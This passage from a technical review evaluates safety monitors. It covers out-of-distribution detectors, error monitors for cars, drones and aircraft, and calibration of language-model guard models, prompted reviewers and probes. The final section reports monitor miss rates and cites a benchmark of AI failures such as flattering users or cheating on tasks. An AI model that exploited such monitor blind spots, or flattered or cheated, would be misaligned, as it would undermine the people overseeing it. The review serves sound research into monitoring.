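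*Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) notes that papers that cite one another switch between the two conventions without saying so. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) adds a third label, "FNR@95", for the false-alarm rate at a 5% miss rate. A survey, *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), defines the measure as the share of out-of-distribution images that the detector accepts as normal, but then interprets it as a tendency to raise false alarms.

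For a monitor, the miss rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is more useful, because developers can set the threshold with normal data alone. A threshold set to catch 95% of foreign images depends on which foreign images are in the test. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, recommend using one threshold for every foreign set. They tried this with ODIN, a refinement of the softmax score, on a classifier for CIFAR-10. At 5% false alarms, ODIN missed 4.3% of the images from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small object photographs, but 50.9% of the house numbers. Another detector, SNGP, missed 14.1% of the Tiny ImageNet images and 5.0% of the house numbers. A miss rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which foreign set was used.

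### A p-value for each image

Raw scores from different detectors are not comparable, since one may be a probability and another a distance. Novello and colleagues convert each score into a *conformal p-value*, using n normal calibration images:

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration images that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1)

With 999 calibration images, nine of which score at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 10/1,000, or 1%. A low p-value means that few normal images look this strange. If a monitor raises an alarm whenever the p-value is 1% or less, its false-alarm rate is at most 1% on average. This is the rank rule of the pedestrian alarm in another form. (The paper prints the inequality in this formula the wrong way round, which would give the strangest images the highest p-values.)

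This guarantee is also an average over calibration sets. With any single set, the false-alarm rate follows the Beta law described earlier. Novello and colleagues demonstrated this with SVHN as the normal data, because the dataset includes 531,131 extra images. They divided these into 53 calibration sets of 10,000. For each set, they raised an alarm at p-values of 10% or less and measured the false-alarm rate on the more than 520,000 remaining images.

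In theory, these rates should average 10% with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, so about nine in ten should fall between 9.5% and 10.5%. The 53 measured rates closely matched this distribution. All the images came from one source, so the experiment confirms the calculation but does not test whether the rate would hold on other traffic.

At a target false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the same 10,000 calibration images would give a true rate between about 0.05% and 0.16% nine times out of ten. A monitor designed for 1,000 false alarms a day could produce 1,600.

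### Correcting for a lucky sample

Tests have the same problem, because the normal test images may happen to produce unusually few false alarms. Novello and colleagues therefore replace the measured false-alarm rate with a higher one, using a method from *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021). If F(τ) is the true false-alarm rate at threshold τ and F⁺(τ) is the corrected rate, the method guarantees

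P( F(τ) ≤ F⁺(τ) for every τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability is over the draw of normal images, and δ is the accepted risk of a draw for which the guarantee fails. Because the guarantee covers every threshold at once, a developer can look at all the results before choosing a threshold.

The simplest correction adds the same amount, √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), at every threshold. With 10,000 normal images and δ = 1%, that is 1.6 percentage points. A measured rate of 10% becomes 11.6%, which is still informative, but 0.1% becomes 1.7%. Novello and colleagues chose a "Monte Carlo" correction that adds less at low rates.

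They correct the AUROC by redrawing the ROC curve with F⁺ on the horizontal axis, which moves the curve to the right and reduces the area under it. The correction does not account for random variation in the sample of foreign images, so the detection rate could still be too high.

The table shows the effect on the two simple scores at δ = 1%. ImageNet-200 is a set of photographs in 200 categories. "Near" foreign images resemble the normal ones and "far" ones do not. Each cell gives the measured value, then the corrected one.

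| Normal data, foreign data | Score | AUROC | False-alarm rate at 5% misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | Softmax | 0.877 → 0.866 | 53.6% → 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10, near | Nearest neighbour | 0.907 → 0.897 | 34.5% → 36.7% |
| CIFAR-10, far | Softmax | 0.910 → 0.900 | 31.4% → 33.5% |
| CIFAR-10, far | Nearest neighbour | 0.931 → 0.922 | 23.9% → 25.8% |
| ImageNet-200, near | Softmax | 0.833 → 0.819 | 55.3% → 57.7% |
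| ImageNet-200, near | Nearest neighbour | 0.818 → 0.803 | 60.4% → 62.9% |
| ImageNet-200, far | Softmax | 0.902 → 0.888 | 35.4% → 38.3% |
| ImageNet-200, far | Nearest neighbour | 0.935 → 0.923 | 26.5% → 29.7% |

The correction lowered the AUROC of all 18 detectors by 0.008 to 0.020. Novello and colleagues note that this is a lot for a benchmark where new methods often beat earlier ones by a fraction of a point. But the detector with the highest AUROC in each comparison stayed the same, because all the scores fell by similar amounts.

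For someone running a monitor, the uncorrected false-alarm rates are already the bigger problem. Even with an AUROC of 0.931, the detector has to flag about a quarter of normal images to catch 95% of far foreign ones, and it makes little difference whether the exact figure is 24% or 26%.

The correction is larger when there is less data. Novello and colleagues also applied it, with δ = 5%, to ADBench, a collection of anomaly-detection datasets covering medical records, network traffic and text as well as images. Many of these datasets have far fewer test cases than OpenOOD. Most AUROCs fell by between 0.05 and 0.20, enough to make many detectors indistinguishable from guessing. On one dataset of speech recordings, all 13 detectors had AUROCs of 0.50 or slightly above before the correction and between 0.31 and 0.37 after it.

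Some of the largest ADBench corrections are probably mistakes. On the musk dataset, one detector's AUROC fell from a perfect 1.00 to 0.22, while another's fell only from 0.94 to 0.83. A perfect detector can catch every anomaly without a false alarm, so the correction could lower its AUROC to 0.22 only by raising a measured false-alarm rate of zero to about 78%. The same correction would then raise every other rate to at least 78%, so the second detector's AUROC could not have been as high as 0.83.

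### Foreign images that are not foreign

The correction assumes that the test's labels are right, but they are often wrong in tests that use ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked 400 random images from each of the common foreign sets for objects from those categories. They found such objects in 59.5% of the images from Places, 57.0% from Species and 41.6% from SSB-hard, but only 4.9% from OpenImage-O.

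Sometimes a whole category overlaps. Places includes hayfields, and "hay" is an ImageNet category. In other images, an object from an ImageNet category appears in the background. One photograph shows a foreign animal, a flying fox, in front of oranges, which are an ImageNet category. A strong classifier recognized the oranges with high confidence, and the test counted this as a miss. A weaker classifier mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey, with low confidence, and the test counted this as a correct detection of a foreign image.

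Let c be the share of the foreign set that contains normal objects, and suppose these images score like any other normal images. A perfect detector's AUROC is then 1 − c/2, and at 5% false alarms it appears to miss 0.95c of the foreign set. If c is at most 5%, it can catch 95% of the set with no false alarms. Above that, it has to flag normal images too, and its false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.05/c.

| Foreign set | Contains normal objects | AUROC of a perfect detector | Its miss rate at 5% false alarms | Its false-alarm rate at 5% misses |
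|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 0.70 | 57% | 92% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 0.79 | 40% | 88% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 0.98 | 5% | 0% |

A real detector can score higher than this by mistake, because it may overlook a normal object in the background and flag the image. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the normal objects, measured miss rates fell by more than half in some cases, and the better of two detectors improved more. They also built a clean foreign set, NINCO, by checking each of its 5,879 images. OpenOOD v1.5 uses NINCO in its near group on ImageNet, but the group's other dataset is SSB-hard.

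Normal sets contain errors too. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 2,597 images from ImageNet's validation set that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 categories. Annotators found that 655 clearly belonged to none of the categories and 962 did belong to one, but they could not settle the other 980. One of the 655 showed a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled "electric ray".

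These 655 images are a very hard test because people had already mistaken them for normal ones. At a 5% false-alarm rate, every combination of classifier and detector missed at least 51% of them. Among detectors added to classifiers trained on ImageNet, the best missed 64.4%.

### Near, far and merely unusual

The choice of foreign data can also determine which detector scores best. With ImageNet-1K as the normal data and a ResNet-50 network, the softmax score had an AUROC of 0.760 on near data and 0.852 on far data, while the nearest-neighbour distance had 0.711 and 0.902. A developer who tested only on far data would choose the nearest-neighbour distance, which does worse on near data. Zhang and colleagues found no method that scored best on all their benchmarks.

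For the CIFAR datasets, the benchmark sorts out-of-distribution data into near and far by content, so digits and textures count as far from photographs of animals. ImageNet's categories are too varied for this, so its out-of-distribution sets are sorted by how hard detectors found them. Any gap between near and far results on ImageNet is therefore partly a result of the sorting.

The standard tests also leave out many harmless inputs that could cause false alarms. A blurry photograph of a dog still shows a dog, and a classifier may label it correctly. OpenOOD v1.5 includes a "full-spectrum" test that counts blurred images, drawings and newly collected photographs of the usual categories as normal. All the detectors did markedly worse on this test. A camera in daily use produces many such images, so a false-alarm rate measured only on clean ones is likely to be too low.

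### Tuning on the test's own foreign data

Developers tune the settings of many detectors on examples of foreign data and usually check the result on other images from the same dataset. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, show that this check is not enough, because a detector may learn to recognize that dataset rather than foreign images in general.

They fitted each detector twice, once on half of a foreign dataset and once only on different foreign datasets. They tested both versions on the other half of the first dataset. The table gives average AUROCs for a linear detector that uses the network's full summary of the image, a detector with a single tuned constant, and a score with nothing to tune.

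| Detector | ImageNet-1K: same foreign set / others only | CIFAR-100: same foreign set / others only |
|---|---|---|
| Linear detector | 0.989 / 0.917 | 0.945 / 0.747 |
| One constant | 0.899 / 0.894 | 0.823 / 0.808 |
| Nothing to tune | 0.891 | 0.808 |

On CIFAR-100, the linear detector looked excellent, but on unfamiliar foreign data it did worse than the score with nothing to tune. Lee and Kang explain the gap geometrically. A linear detector looks for the direction in which foreign images differ from normal ones. Let Δ be the displacement from the average normal image to the average image of the foreign set in the test, and θ the angle between Δ and the average displacement of the other foreign sets. Measured in standard deviations of the score, the separation that the detector loses on unfamiliar data is

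‖Δ‖ (1 − cos θ)

If all foreign sets differed from normal images in the same direction, θ would be zero and nothing would be lost. The formula's values had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured gaps across 274 combinations of network and detector input.

OpenOOD v1.5 reserves a separate foreign set for tuning. Lee and Kang found that choosing one constant on this set did not inflate the results. Their criticism applies to detectors that fit many numbers to foreign data.

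### Results from 2026

Detectors still struggle with near data. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) adds an extra signal to each of 18 detectors and tests them on OpenOOD's three standard ImageNet networks. One combination has AUROCs of 0.779 to 0.800 on near data and 0.908 to 0.944 on far data. In 2023, the best detector that could be added to an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 0.782 on near data. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) claims the best results on the ImageNet benchmark with another network, and SSB-hard was by far the hardest foreign set for its detector. Because so much of SSB-hard contains normal objects, some of the remaining errors may come from the labels.

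Detectors that work on photographs may not work on other data. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials, using 264 combinations of normal and foreign data. The best detector that used no labelled foreign examples had an average AUROC of 0.531, barely better than guessing.

### Ten thousand alarms a day

A monitor that checks a million normal inputs a day with a 1% false-alarm rate raises 10,000 false alarms a day. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take 333 hours, or about 42 people working eight-hour days. The nearest-neighbour detector for ImageNet-200 would raise about 265,000 false alarms a day at the threshold that catches 95% of far foreign images. These tests don't show whether its alarms would coincide with the classifier's mistakes.

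Suppose a developer claims a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1%, which would still mean up to 1,000 false alarms a day. By the rule of three, testing the detector on 3,000 normal images without a single false alarm would support the claim with 95% confidence. But a detector with a true rate of 0.05%, half the claimed limit, would have only a 22% chance of passing this test. A larger test can allow a few false alarms and still support the claim.

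| Normal test images | False alarms allowed | Chance that a detector with a true rate of 0.05% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 22% |
| 10,500 | 5 | 57% |
| 17,000 | 10 | 76% |

The test images have to be truly normal, as well as independent and typical of the monitor's traffic. The 655 foreign images that Rozumnyi and colleagues found make up 1.3% of ImageNet's validation set. A perfect detector would flag all of them, and the test would count each one as a false alarm. Unless these images were removed, the set could not confirm a false-alarm rate of 0.1% for any detector that works properly, however large the set was.

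## Whether alarms catch errors: monitors for image classifiers, drones and cars

A classifier can correctly label images unlike its training data and still make mistakes on familiar ones, so even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images may be poor at detecting errors. Suppose a classifier for road scenes processes 1,000 images, 100 of them taken in weather absent from its training data.

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
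|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | 855 | 45 |
| Foreign image | 40 | 60 |

A perfect OOD detector flags the 100 foreign images and nothing else, which gives it an AUROC of 1 in a standard OOD test. But it catches only 60 of the 105 errors, and 40 of its alarms are for images the classifier got right. Suppose a second detector flags 40 errors on familiar images and, among the foreign images, 50 errors and 10 correct answers. It catches 86% of the errors, and 90% of its alarms are for real errors. In an OOD test it would score much worse than the first, with 40 false alarms and 40 missed foreign images.

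### Two early benchmarks

In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021), Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues tested three monitors on 79 datasets. The monitors watched LeNet, a small, old neural network, trained on either German traffic signs or CIFAR-10 photographs. The foreign data came in five kinds: new categories, noise, shifts such as snow or rotation, damage so severe that the image lost its meaning, and adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to fool the classifier.

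The three monitors watched different parts of the classifier. The first, like the auto-encoders described earlier, flagged images that it rebuilt badly. The second, Outside-the-Box, recorded the range of activity inside the network during training and flagged images whose activity fell outside that range. The third, ODIN, used the network's output.

The main score was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a monitor that is always right, 0 for guessing and −1 for one that is always wrong. In the tests with new categories, no monitor scored above 0.23. Ferreira and colleagues concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than a random one. However, the monitor that rebuilt images scored 0.81 on traffic signs in heavy snow and 0.47 on photographs in thick fog.

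They also measured the effect of letting an alarm cancel the classifier's answer. Adding a monitor lowered the classifier's score from 0.96 to between 0.50 and 0.64 on familiar traffic signs, and from 0.74 to at most 0.64 on familiar photographs.

Some of these results probably reflect the set-up more than the monitors. In one test, ODIN flagged 99% of familiar traffic signs, although the researchers had set its threshold at the low end of its confidence on training images, so it should have flagged few of them. The results reported for rotated photographs are no false alarms, a detection rate of 71% and a correlation of zero. These figures are possible together only if the test contained almost no familiar images. In the OpenOOD tests described earlier, which used stronger networks, OOD detectors were clearly better than guessing at recognizing foreign images.

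In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested whether out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, which flag foreign images, also catch a classifier's errors. They paired each of three sets of familiar images with nine foreign sets and used two networks, for 54 scenarios. Because they knew which images were foreign, they could simulate a perfect OOD detector and count the errors it caught. When the foreign images showed new categories, it caught less than 93% of the errors in the median scenario. It did worse on blurred, pixelated or brightened images and on adversarial ones, where it also rejected many correct answers.

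Even the 93% depends on having many foreign images in the test. Suppose a classifier is wrong about every foreign image and 5% of familiar ones. A perfect OOD detector catches 95% of the errors if half the images are foreign, but 17% if 1% are foreign, which is more typical of a system in use.

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors in pairs, first on finding foreign images and then on finding errors, and the two rankings differed. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out in the same way on foreign images. The absolute results somewhat overstate the monitors' performance, because the researchers used the threshold that gave the best F1 score for each of the five monitors other than Outside-the-Box.

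They also argue that nobody can say exactly which inputs count as "foreign". One of their networks classified 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, 80.4% after the researchers doubled the brightness factor, and 37.9% at a factor of four. Any cut-off between familiar and foreign images would be arbitrary here, but the network's labels can still be checked against the correct ones. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, aims to detect errors for the same reason.

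Changing the goal also changes how developers should build a monitor. Most monitors learn what is normal from all the training images, including those the classifier gets wrong. Removing the misclassified images takes almost no extra effort. When Guérin and colleagues did this for a simple version of Outside-the-Box, the share of errors the monitor caught rose slightly, from 75% to 77%, and precision stayed at 68%.

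### Unsure of the label or unfamiliar with the image

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of these detectors do not even measure whether an input is foreign. Confidence scores measure how unsure the classifier is about which label to choose, and feature distances depend only on the features the classifier learned. Learning to separate cars from trucks does not require a network to learn what distinguishes either from a dog, so it may confidently label a dog a truck.

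To measure how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on labelled examples of both familiar and foreign images, which a real detector would not have. Even this classifier could not fully separate the two on hard datasets, where its AUROC was still below 0.95 with the largest network they tried, pretrained on internet-scale data. A real detector does worse because its designers do not know in advance which features matter, and the best features for one foreign set can be bad for another.

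They also looked at ImageNet photographs that show objects from several categories. Classifiers have low confidence on these, and confidence scores separated them from foreign images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. An alarm on such a photograph is a mistake for an OOD detector but may be useful for an error detector, since a classifier that gives two labels similar scores is more likely to choose the wrong one. The low AUROC is therefore evidence against using confidence to detect foreign images, but not against using it to predict errors.

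The same distinction matters in their language test. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was 96.3% accurate on familiar data. At the usual threshold, confidence scores failed to flag over 95% of the examples from another collection, SNLI. But SNLI uses the same task and the same three labels, so an error monitor should not raise an alarm when the model answers correctly.

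Li and colleagues ask developers to decide whether they want a system to detect changed inputs or to cope with them. The two aims can conflict. Training a network to be unsure about a set of unfamiliar images improved detection on most of their tests, but reduced the network's accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

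Counting caught errors is still not enough, because some errors are harmless and some alarms are expensive. A car that overlooks a pedestrian far away on the pavement may be in no danger of hitting anyone. Guérin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that take the consequences into account. Let S be the safety that results from a prediction and M the progress on the mission, both added up over the rest of the run. The measures are averages over all test cases:

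safety gain = average of [S with the monitor − S without it]

residual hazard = average of [S with a perfect model − S with the monitor]

availability cost = average of [M without the monitor − M with it]

The first two measures add up to the total hazard of the system without a monitor. In the simplest version, every undetected error counts as one unit of lost safety and every false alarm as one unit of lost progress. The three measures are then the fractions of cases that are true alarms, misses and false alarms.

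Suppose a drone attempts 1,000 landings, of which 50 would be unsafe. Monitor A stops 40 of the unsafe landings and 95 safe ones, so 10 unsafe landings go ahead. Divided by the 1,000 attempts, these counts give a safety gain of 0.040, an availability cost of 0.095 and a residual hazard of 0.010. Monitor B raises fewer alarms. It stops 30 unsafe landings and 19 safe ones, so 20 unsafe landings go ahead.

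Which monitor is better depends on how many lost good landings are as bad as one unsafe landing. The table gives the total loss for each option, measured in lost good landings.

| Cost of one unsafe landing | No monitor | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 100 | 29 |
| 5 | 250 | 145 | 119 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 1,095 | 2,019 |

Monitor B is the best choice if avoiding one unsafe landing is worth losing between about 0.6 and 7.6 good ones, and monitor A is best if it is worth losing more. If a crash could kill someone, A is clearly the better choice. If an unsafe landing might only scratch a delivery drone's casing, B could be the better choice, or no monitor at all.

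This calculation assumes that stopping a landing is safe. If one stopped landing in 20 led to an accident, A's 135 alarms would cause about seven accidents and reduce its gain from 40 to 33.

### The same monitor under two scoring rules

Guérin and colleagues applied the measures to three systems and scored each in two ways. The first was an image classifier for CIFAR-10, tested on ordinary images and on copies with altered brightness. Two versions of a monitor checked for unusual features. One used features from the classifier, and the other used features from a separate auto-encoder.

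When the target was the classifier's errors, the auto-encoder version had a safety gain of 0.184 and an availability cost of 0.304, while the version based on the classifier's own features had 0.074 and 0.154. Dividing the gains by the share of answers that were wrong, and the costs by the share that were right, shows that the auto-encoder version caught 57% of the errors and rejected 45% of the correct answers. The feature-based version caught 23% of the errors and rejected 23% of the correct answers, which is what random alarms would do. When the target was altered images instead, the auto-encoder version had a much higher gain than the other version. This shows that it detected changes in brightness well, but it is little evidence of whether the classifier would fail.

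The second system was a simulated car with an emergency brake. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and the researchers disturbed the camera image with smoke, sun flare and ten other faults in 53 runs. The monitor stopped the car if the image lost contrast or if a detected pedestrian appeared too suddenly to be plausible.

| Scoring rule | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
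|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of the pedestrian detector, frame by frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught three quarters of the errors when scored frame by frame, with a modest false-alarm rate. Over whole runs, it prevented half the accidents but cut driving time by 80%, mainly because a single alarm ended the run. If each frame has an independent 6.5% chance of raising a false alarm, half the cars will have stopped after about ten frames, and the runs lasted 220 frames. The accident figures are rough because only eight of the 53 runs (15%) had accidents without the monitor, and it prevented four of them.

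The third system finds an emergency landing place for a drone that has lost track of its position. A network labels each part of a low-resolution camera image as road, building, vegetation and so on, and proposes circular landing zones. The monitor re-examines each zone at full resolution and rejects it if it contains a road or a building. If no zone is left, the drone cuts its motors and opens a parachute where it is. The researchers tested the monitor on 420 images and reported only the other two measures, because availability does not matter in an emergency.

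The monitor had a safety gain of 0.805 and a residual hazard of 0.195 when judged on single zones, but 0.108 and 0.212 when judged on where the drone finally landed. The first pair adds up to 1, so those figures are apparently shares of the unsafe zones. The comparable figure for landings is the share of the total hazard that the monitor removed, which is 0.108 out of 0.320, or 34%. The monitor still looks far less useful by that measure. Judging single zones ignores false alarms, but rejecting a good zone can leave the drone with only its parachute, possibly above a road. On some images the monitor made the landing more dangerous.

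### What OOD detectors are still good for

OOD detectors are still useful. For categories that the classifier does not know, like the dog in the earlier road-scene example, finding foreign images and finding errors are the same task. An OOD detector can also reject an input before the watched system processes it, because nobody has tested the system under such conditions.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, make this case with an experiment on aircraft landing. Guérin, a co-author, had argued in 2022 that researchers should judge monitors by whether they catch errors. The group now treats OOD detection as one of three complementary kinds of monitoring. They monitored a network that locates the runway in a camera image. One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the range the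 system was designed for. An OOD detector checked four simple properties of the image, such as brightness and the amount of edges. An error monitor checked whether the network's internal values resembled those from its correct detections in training.

The table gives the results on 2,212 synthetic images of runways that were not in the training data, converted to numbers per 1,000 images.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors remaining | Good images rejected |
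|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 |
| Operating conditions | 46 | 156 | 159 |
| OOD detector | 41 | 161 | 150 |
| Error monitor | 40 | 162 | 66 |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 |

The monitors caught mostly different errors, which is why Dario and colleagues call them complementary. But monitors that raise alarms almost at random will also seem complementary, because their alarms rarely coincide. The OOD detector rejected 20% of the images with errors and 19% of those without, so it predicted errors hardly better than chance. The check on operating conditions did little better, rejecting 23% and 20%. Only the error monitor was clearly selective, rejecting 20% of the images with errors and 8% of those without.

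The OOD detector was more useful when the researchers damaged the images. Under the strongest noise, the network made errors on 82% of images. The detector rejected every image, while the error monitor caught only 6% of the errors. The error monitor depends on the network's internal values, which noise can disrupt. An OOD detector that uses only the image avoids this problem.

The detector can also be far too cautious. In the thickest fog, the network still located the runway correctly in 71% of images, but the detector rejected 95% of all images. Dario and colleagues consider this rejection rate acceptable because such conditions are rare. That may be reasonable for noise from a broken camera, but less so at an airport where fog is common. They conclude that all three kinds of monitor still reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

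Their experiment also shows that the three measures are useful for comparing different kinds of monitors. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the same measures to a monitor of a car's perception software.

### Retraining the watched system

A monitor's results also depend on which errors the watched system makes, and those errors change with every update. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested this with a simulated car. A neural network drove the car, and a separate monitor without machine learning detected obstacles with a laser scanner and applied the brakes. The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and left the monitor unchanged.

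They ran each version of the network through 2,400 scenarios, made from 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random variations. They first let the network drive without the monitor and recorded every crash. Then they replayed the run and let the monitor brake only during the last two seconds before the crash. This limit isolates the monitor's effect, because an earlier false alarm could have slowed the car and prevented the dangerous situation.

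The crash rate with the monitor is

crashes with the monitor = crashes without it × (1 − share prevented)

The table gives the results with twice the usual number of vehicles.

| Stage of training | Crashes per km without monitor | Share prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.278 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.220 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.213 |
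| 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

Between stages 2 and 5, the network improved enough that the car crashed 26% less often without the monitor. But the monitor's miss rate rose from 25% to 40%, so the car crashed 18% more often with it. The network had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could have prevented, so a larger share of the remaining crashes were too hard for the monitor to prevent.

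This result undermines a shortcut for estimating the crash rate of a complete car, which is to measure the monitor's miss rate once and multiply it by the crash rate of each new network. Measuring the complete car directly takes a great deal of driving, since crashes should be very rare, and the shortcut would take much less. Averaged over the four levels of traffic, it would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre for stage 5, when the actual rate was 0.174.

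The paper gives no margins of error, and with at most 600 crashes per network at each traffic level, an 18% difference at one level could be partly chance. But at all four levels, the car with the monitor crashed more often at stage 5 than at stage 2, and the share of crashes prevented fell by at least 14 percentage points.

No one knows how often this happens in real cars. The simulated car crashed every few kilometres even at its best, and the researchers trained only one network. The set-up also allowed the monitor to prevent crashes but not to cause them. Terrosi and colleagues say the result proves that the effect can occur, and they conclude that developers must test the network and monitor together whenever the network changes.

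The test cases have to change as well. Failures recorded from an earlier version of the watched system will include many that the new version no longer produces. A monitor retested on those recordings could score as well as before while missing more of the failures that still occur.

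## Language-model monitors: calibrated scores and thresholds that fail on new traffic

Most monitors for language models use other models as detectors. A *guard model* is a language model trained only to classify text as safe or unsafe. A *prompted reviewer* is a general-purpose model instructed to look for problems in the text. An *activation probe* is a small classifier that takes the watched model's internal values as input.

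Guard models, reviewers and probes can all produce a score as well as a verdict. With a guard model or a reviewer, developers usually take the probability it assigns to answering "unsafe", or ask it to state its confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. A probe outputs a probability directly. A score of 90% may be right far less than 90% of the time, so developers who set an alarm at that score may get more false alarms than they expect.

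### Measuring probability calibration

Suppose a reviewer rates 1,000 messages and gives each one a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being harmful.

| Stated probability | Messages | Harmful messages | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 30 | 5% | 5 points |
| 50% | 300 | 90 | 30% | 20 points |
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 20 points |

A *reliability diagram* plots the observed share against the stated probability. With perfect probability calibration, every point lies on the diagonal. Here all three points lie below it, because the reviewer overstates the danger. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of messages:

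0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.11

The *Brier score* is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a harmful message and 0 for a harmless one. A lower score is better. The score depends on both calibration and how well the probabilities separate harmful messages from harmless ones. The next table compares the reviewer with two other ways of assigning probabilities to the same messages.

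| Probabilities | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the reviewer stated them | 0.11 | 0.130 | 0.81 |
| Corrected to 5%, 30% and 70% | 0 | 0.113 | 0.81 |
| 19% for every message | 0 | 0.154 | 0.50 |

The last two rows both have an ECE of zero, but their Brier scores differ. One of them gives every message a score of 19%, the overall share of harmful messages, which is useless for finding the harmful ones.

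In practice, too, monitors can rank cases well but give poor probabilities. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng et al., 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model whose developer trained it specifically to answer questions with calibrated probabilities, on 44 benchmarks for ten kinds of failure, such as flattering the user or cheating on a task. With one generic question per benchmark, Jev had a median AUROC of 0.886. Its median ECE was 0.168, compared with about 0.074 expected from random variation alone on samples of this size, mainly because Jev's average probability did not match the share of bad cases in each benchmark.

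Any detector can have this problem, because its probabilities are right only for a particular base rate. Suppose the base rate changes from π to π′, while harmful and harmless messages each look the same as before. The odds, p/(1 − p), then have to change as follows:

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

If a monitor's stated 90% probability of harm is correct when half of all messages are harmful, the correct probability falls to 8.3% when 1 in 100 messages is harmful. Guo and colleagues suggest fitting a new threshold on ten labelled cases from the new source. This improved F1 where Jev had raised too few alarms at a threshold of 50%, but lowered it by 0.025 on the benchmarks with the most reliable labels.

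### Guard models and general-purpose models

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested how well four guard models and six general-purpose models decide whether to flag items from public safety benchmarks. All the models judged the same items, about 200 per benchmark, roughly half of them harmful. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. Hu left out a seventh, on everyday morality, because the guard models were not built for it. The calibration error here compares a model's confidence in its verdict, whether or not it flagged the item, with how often the verdict was right.

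| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 |
| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 |
| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 |

Llama Guard 3 raises far fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model but misses almost twice as much harmful content. Which is better depends on how common harmful messages are. Of a million messages with 1,000 harmful ones, the average general-purpose model would catch 818 and raise about 329,000 false alarms, while Llama Guard 3 would catch 655 and raise about 48,000. The general-purpose model would be the better choice only if one miss were worse than about 1,700 false alarms. If half the messages were harmful, that figure would fall to 1.7.

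WildGuard and Aegis did better than the general-purpose average on both kinds of error, so not every guard model has this trade-off. However, each model's training data overlapped with one of the six benchmarks. ShieldGemma's high miss rate is partly due to its narrow definition of harm. Its policy covers only four types, and it missed most of the harmful items in a benchmark that covers many more.

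The general-purpose models also differ widely from their average. Across all seven benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful ones. Without Llama-3.1-8B, the average false-alarm rate in the table would be about 23%. Qwen2.5-32B, the largest of the six, had a false-alarm rate of about 20% and a miss rate of about 9% on the same items. All six are fairly small open models, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest models available now.

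All six general-purpose models were overconfident. Hu corrected this with *temperature scaling*, which divides the log-odds of each answer by a constant T that the developer fits on labelled data. The best values of T ranged from 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. With T = 9, a stated probability of 99% becomes 62%. The correction reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6, but it didn't change any verdicts or the ranking of items by confidence, so Llama-3.1-8B still flags 85% of harmless items. Because half the test items were harmful, the developer would have to fit T again for traffic where harm is rare.

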